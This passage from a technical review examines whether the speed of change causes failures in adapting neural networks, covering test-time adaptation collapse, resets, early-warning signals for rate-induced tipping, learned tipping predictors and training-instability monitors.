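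Intermediate domains helped only when they were in roughly the right order. When Huang and colleagues reversed the order, accuracy fell to 90.7% on rotated digits and 79.8% on Portraits, below the results with no intermediate domains. Early steps also mattered more than late ones. On Portraits, omitting feature movement from the early part of the chain reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 83.1%, while omitting it from the late part reduced accuracy only to 86.1%. An early error affects every later step, so equal spacing may not be best.

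### When the stream sets the pace

A deployed system cannot choose how many intermediate domains it receives. In test-time adaptation, a trained network updates itself on the unlabelled inputs that arrive while it is in use. Many methods build on Tent, which adjusts the scale and offset in a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. As in self-training, the network learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

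*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this setting called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each photograph has two kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. One fades while the other strengthens, in steps of 0.25 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. Depending on the stream, each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, so a network that updates once per batch of 64 makes about 16, 31 or 78 updates before the next change. At medium difficulty, the transition from one corruption to another takes about 34 steps.

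Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the earlier benchmark, CIN-C, which switches abruptly between corruptions. Press and colleagues also chose the severities so that a baseline network that never adapts has nearly constant accuracy. A fall in an adapting network's accuracy therefore cannot come from harder images. They define collapse as accuracy dropping below this baseline.

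| Method | CIN-C: 750,000 images, abrupt changes | CCC at medium difficulty: 7.5 million images, smooth changes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA and EATA give uncertain or repetitive predictions less influence on training, and EATA also keeps the weights close to their original values. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the network and restores a few random weights at every update. RDumb is ETA plus a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 updates.

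### Speed or duration?

The CCC results suggest that collapse depends more on the length of the stream than on the speed of change. ETA does well through the older benchmark's 750,000 images, where changes are abrupt, but collapses on CCC, which is longer and where every change is smooth. At 2,000 images per step, the medium version of CCC roughly matches the older benchmark in difficulty and speed, so length is the most obvious difference. But the published accuracies are averages over all three speeds, so faster change may still cause earlier collapse.

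More direct evidence comes from data that do not change. On a fixed corruption, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then slowly declined. Press and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with two classes of points in a plane. They rotated the points slightly, added noise and ran Tent on these fixed data for 60,000 updates. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it rose at first and then collapsed as the model began to use the noise to make confident predictions.

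Nothing moves after the initial shift, so this is not rate-induced tipping. Training lowers its loss as intended, but the most confident classifier is not the most accurate one. The method that only recalculates normalisation statistics supports this explanation. It starts afresh on each batch, so it cannot accumulate damage, and it stays more accurate than the unadapted network at all three difficulty levels.

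On CIFAR-10, a simpler data set with ten classes, Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images. Performance also depends on the type of network. EATA avoids collapse with the standard ResNet-50 image classifier, but with a vision transformer its accuracy on the medium stream is 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb.

### What resetting does

A reset discards both useful adaptation and accumulated damage. Resetting does little harm here because ETA adapts quickly. In the tests that Press and colleagues used to choose the interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. The shortest interval ends before ETA has fully adapted. Accuracy varies by less than one percentage point for intervals between 500 and 2,000 updates.

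Resets do not guarantee an improvement. On the hardest version of CCC, one transformer was 9.3% accurate without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. This meets Press and colleagues' definition of collapse, even though RDumb returns the network to its original weights every 1,000 updates.

Resets at a fixed interval also happen whether or not anything has gone wrong. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead uses two drift detectors to trigger resets. One uses the entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, and the other uses KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. In nine runs on the medium stream, covering all three speeds, accuracy was two to three percentage points higher than with RDumb. Each run had a million images, so the improvement has not yet been shown over the full 7.5 million.

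Resetting works on these streams because the original network is a usable starting point for every corruption. On Kumar and colleagues' rotating digits, however, the source classifier failed on the target, and gradual self-training succeeded by building on each earlier step. Resetting to the source weights near the end of that sequence would bring back the large jump the intermediate steps were meant to avoid.

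## How can one tell that speed caused a failure, and can it be foreseen?

To show that speed caused a failure, an experiment has to change only the speed. ETA collapsed on the long image streams, but its accuracy also declined on a corruption that never changed, so the collapse alone doesn't show that ETA failed to keep up.

### One change at several speeds

Every run starts from the same saved parameters. The loss passes through the same intermediate stages to the same final form, but over a different number of updates in each run, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The learning rate stays constant. After the loss reaches its final form, each run continues training until its results level off.

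In this design the slowest run gets 9,900 more updates than the fastest, a kind of confound that also affected the plasticity experiments. The fast run can make up the difference by training longer on the original loss before the change begins. But extra training may itself alter a network, for instance by enlarging its weights, so a second set of fast runs should use the extra updates on the final loss instead. If speed caused the failure, the failure should appear in both sets.

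Repeating the test at another learning rate helps identify the cause. With small steps and little noise, the outcome depends only on the learning rate times the number of updates, so halving the rate should double the shortest safe duration. If the failure comes from Adam's average of squared gradients, which takes roughly a thousand updates to adjust, the shortest safe duration should depend much less on the learning rate.

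The long final period shows whether the parameter was only lagging or had escaped. On the two-valley curve that slides 1.5 to the left, with a learning rate of 0.1, a slide of 12 updates leaves the parameter 0.93 behind the left minimum. A slide of 11 updates leaves it 1.02 behind, just past the hilltop. The losses at the end of the two slides are nearly equal. After another 40 updates, the first parameter is back at the left minimum and the second is in the right valley, 3 units away.

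Leaving the original basin partway through a change does not settle the outcome either. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, give an example in which p rises smoothly from 0 to 1.7:

dx/dt = −x³/3 + x − p(1.7 − p)

The system starts in the upper of two stable states, which does not exist while p is between about 0.61 and 1.09. In the slowest run, p stays in this range for about 38 units of time, and the system falls to the lower state and stays there. In the fastest run, p crosses the range in about 1.4 units, and the system returns to the upper state.

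One cannot detect reversible tipping from the end state, so the test should also record the largest gap during the change. Ordinary lag grows smoothly with speed, but a reversible excursion should appear abruptly at some critical speed.

### What each cause predicts

The entries in this table are inferences from the theory and experiments discussed so far, not findings from a test of this kind.

| Cause | Effect of making the change slower | After long training on the final loss | Further check |
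|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | The gap shrinks, roughly in proportion to speed | The gap closes | Fast and slow runs reach the same solution |
| Rate-induced tipping | Failure stops below a critical speed | The run stays in another basin | The slow run stays near the original minimum at every stage |
| Disappearance of the minimum | Failure persists, though a very fast change may avoid it | The run stays elsewhere, even if the minimum returns | Slow runs all leave at about the same stage of the change |
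| Escape by noise | The risk per update may fall, but noise has more time to act | The run stays in another basin unless noise moves it again | Results vary between random seeds, and larger batches reduce the risk |
| Accumulated pseudolabel error | Smaller shifts help at first, but more rounds of labelling can add errors | Errors persist or grow while the model labels its own data | True labels along the same path prevent the failure |
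| Loss of plasticity | The effect varies, because damage also builds up with tasks and updates | The network still learns slowly or ends with poor results | A fresh network does better on the final task, and the old one also struggles with unrelated tasks |

Different causes of failure can look alike. Under Adam, abrupt label changes can leave most of a network's units stuck, in which case a fast run would fail permanently while a slow one succeeded, as in rate-induced tipping. Training the failed network on unrelated tasks could distinguish the two causes, because a network with stuck units would learn those tasks badly, while one that had only moved to another basin should learn them normally.

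Measuring the loss along the straight line between the final parameters of the fast and slow runs gives some evidence of whether they ended in the same basin. If there is no barrier along the line, they probably did not end in separate basins, though a high barrier is weaker evidence that they did.

### Why the usual warning signs come late

Most early-warning methods look for critical slowing down, which precedes many bifurcations. As the stable state approaches the bifurcation, the valley around it becomes shallower and the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, which raises the variance of the state and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next.

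Near a stable state with recovery rate k and noise of strength D, the variance is about D/k and the autocorrelation over a time step Δt is about e^(−kΔt). In the quadratic example, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, the recovery rate is 2√μ. As μ falls from 1 to 0.25, the recovery rate halves and the variance doubles, well before the stable state vanishes at μ = 0.

The usual warning signs should appear before rate-induced tipping if the drift speeds up gradually enough for the system to settle at each speed. Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect them, because the valley keeps its shape, but the system trails partway up the valley wall, where recovery is slower than at the floor. In the quadratic example with μ = 1 and a steady drift of speed r, the recovery rate at the trailing position is 2√(1 − r), which falls from 2 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.75.

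A short ramp does not give the system time to settle. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, used the smooth ramp from 0 to 3 at r = 1.25, just below the critical value of 4/3, and added weak noise. When the drift was fastest, at time 0, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and variance did not rise noticeably until later. Both increased before the most likely time of escape, at about 1.5.

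That is early enough to forecast an escape but late to change the schedule. Half of the shift is complete at time 0, 87% at time 0.5 and more than 99% at time 1.5. By the time a controller detected a clear rise in variance, little of the change would be left to slow down.

*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) also reports that both signs rise before rate-induced tipping in a model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. It cautions that they can rise for other reasons, such as a change in the noise. This is a particular problem in network training, where new data or a new learning rate can alter the mini-batch noise without moving the parameters closer to a basin's edge.

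Choosing examples in hindsight can make a warning sign look better than it is. Ritchie and Sieber point out that studies of past climate shifts select records because the system tipped. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) adds that measurements, filters and thresholds chosen to fit past events may give false alarms or miss future events. A fair test on neural networks would include many runs that recovered and fix the warning threshold before anyone knew the outcomes.

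Faster change also leaves less time to respond, even when a bifurcation causes the failure. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a one-metre tube of flowing air. Above a certain power, the air begins to oscillate strongly. They raised the voltage at different constant rates and measured the time between the autocorrelation crossing a threshold and the oscillations starting. This warning time was proportional to the rate raised to the power −0.76, so raising the voltage ten times as fast cut it to about a sixth. Variance rose steeply only when the oscillations began.

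Noise can shorten the warning further. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes how a random escape may happen before there is enough data to calculate the warning signs.

Ritchie and colleagues work backwards from the end of the planned change to find which current states will still reach the desired final state. Their warning measure is the distance from the system's state to the edge of that set, and it does not rely on slower recovery. In a two-variable model of the Atlantic circulation, this measure compared favourably with simple thresholds.

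The calculation needs the system's equations and the rest of the schedule. A training team may know both, but tracing such an edge through billions of parameters is impractical. The team could instead copy the parameters partway through and run the remaining schedule on the copy, though this takes as much compute as finishing the original run.

### Predictors trained on simulated tipping

Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, trained neural networks to predict which individual runs would tip. They simulated three systems: the quadratic example at r = 1.25; the Bautin system, whose state circles a moving centre; and a "compost bomb" model, in which warming soil releases heat and warms further. Every run of a given system had the same external change but different noise.

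In the quadratic example, about 37% of the runs tipped. Autocorrelation did not distinguish these runs from the others beforehand, and variance rose in both groups, so these usual warning signs indicated that the system was under strain but not which runs would tip.

The predictor was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of a time series. Huang and colleagues trained a separate one for each lead time. Accuracy rose from about 60% at 100 time steps before tipping to 95% at 10 steps, while guessing between two equal groups would score 50%. In the quadratic example, 100 steps is one unit of time, so for an escape at time 1.5, the prediction that is about 60% accurate would come at time 0.5, again after 87% of the shift.

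Networks trained at one speed also worked at other speeds for the quadratic and compost models. For the Bautin system, they were accurate mainly near the training speed, though adding data from the other two systems helped considerably.

The larger limitation is that the method assumes a known tipping time. Each network receives data that stop a fixed number of steps before the escape, and runs that do not tip are cut off at matching points. Someone watching a live system would not know which of these networks to use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a model that updates its prediction continuously.

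*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* introduces TipPFN, a transformer trained on about a million simulated prediction tasks. All the tipping in its training data came from three types of bifurcation. At prediction time, TipPFN can also receive complete example runs from the system it is predicting, without retraining.

The researchers tested it on four systems with rate-induced tipping. Each score below is the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a random tipping run than to a random non-tipping one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the method tends to rate the non-tipping run as riskier.

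| System | TipPFN, no examples | One example | Two examples | Trend in variance | Huang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.644 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.440 | 0.273 |
| Bautin | 0.308 | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.451 | 0.538 |
| Compost bomb | 0.767 | 0.623 | 0.665 | 0.481 | 0.678 |
| Atlantic circulation | 0.257 | 0.782 | 0.913 | 0.270 | 0.712 |

Without examples, TipPFN averaged 0.49 over the four systems, so training on bifurcations alone did not give it a general ability to foresee rate-induced tipping. With two examples the average rose to 0.79, although examples made its predictions worse for the compost model. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose one setting for each method by its overall performance on the test systems.

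The comparison with Huang and colleagues' model is not quite fair. That model and some of the others compared with TipPFN needed at least 500 time steps, while TipPFN used at most 128, so the researchers stretched or padded the other models' inputs. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues' model scored 0.273 on the kind of system it was designed for.

The test systems come from fields such as climate, biology and engineering, so it is unclear whether TipPFN would work on training curves. Its need for examples is also a practical obstacle, because a laboratory can rarely repeat its largest training run. The laboratory could record many small runs that tip and many that do not, but whether these would be useful examples for a large run is untested.

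### What monitors of training have measured

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied failures in network training directly. They disturbed training partway through by suddenly raising the learning rate, adding noise to the weights, distorting the gradients and changing the data. They tested GPT-2 language models with 124 to 774 million parameters and reinforcement-learning systems that control simulated robots.

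Good performance did not guarantee stability. On one robot task, a single spike in the learning rate caused a lasting collapse under PPO, while two other algorithms that had scored about as well before the spike kept learning.

One of their measures was gradient coherence, or how much different mini-batches push the parameters in the same direction. It fell sharply right after a disturbance. They also trained a recurrent network on records of undisturbed training, including gradients, losses and optimiser statistics, to produce a compact summary of the training state. The next table gives this summary's largest deviation from normal and the intensity of the short-term spike in instability.

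| Disturbance | Deviation of the summary | Spike intensity | Recovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate spike | 3.22 | 5.01 | none |
| Weight noise | 3.60 | 6.98 | none |
| Gradient flip | 8.35 | 219.30 | 113 steps |

Zhang and colleagues report that such deviations came before visible collapses in performance. They found this order by looking back over a fixed window before each collapse, and they do not claim to predict failures. The table is also hard to read as evidence about permanent collapse, because under their definition a recovery delay of 113 steps means that performance returned to its earlier level.

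The experiments do not separate speed from other causes. The disturbances are sudden, and the main results include no comparison of the same change spread over different numbers of updates. A spike in the learning rate can also push the step size past the curvature limit even if the minimum stays still. These measures could show when a run in the speed test begins to go wrong, but identifying the cause would require comparing the runs.

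### Slowing down, catching up and waiting

Slowing the change or raising the learning rate can prevent rate-induced tipping, but neither helps if the minimum disappears. Another option is to continue the change only after training has caught up. Timing alone can decide the outcome on the two-valley curve. If the curve slides evenly by 1.5 over 11 updates, the parameter leaves the left valley. If it instead jumps by 0.75 at the first update and again at the eleventh, the parameter stays. The lag shrinks to about 0.2 during the pause, so the second jump leaves the parameter just inside its basin.

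Automatic domain randomisation applies a similar rule to robot training. The controller learns in simulation, and the method widens the range of simulated conditions, such as friction or object size, when the controller performs well enough at the edge of the current range. OpenAI tested it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Two controllers trained for about two weeks each, one with manually chosen ranges and one with automatic ranges, and two more trained with automatic ranges over several months.

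Each controller made ten attempts on the real robot hand, always from a solved cube towards the same scramble, and the researchers counted successful rotations and flips. The automatic method transferred better. However, the automatic and manual controllers trained on different ranges of conditions, so this comparison does not show how much the pacing contributed. A closer test would compare the automatic method with a fixed timetable that widens the ranges to the same final values.

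Performance is also an imperfect signal for when to advance the schedule. A network that has moved to another basin may score well there, and the schedule would continue as if the network had tracked the original minimum. In self-training, the signal can fail completely because the model is scored against its own pseudolabels. Checking the model on a small set of newly labelled examples at each stage would be more reliable.
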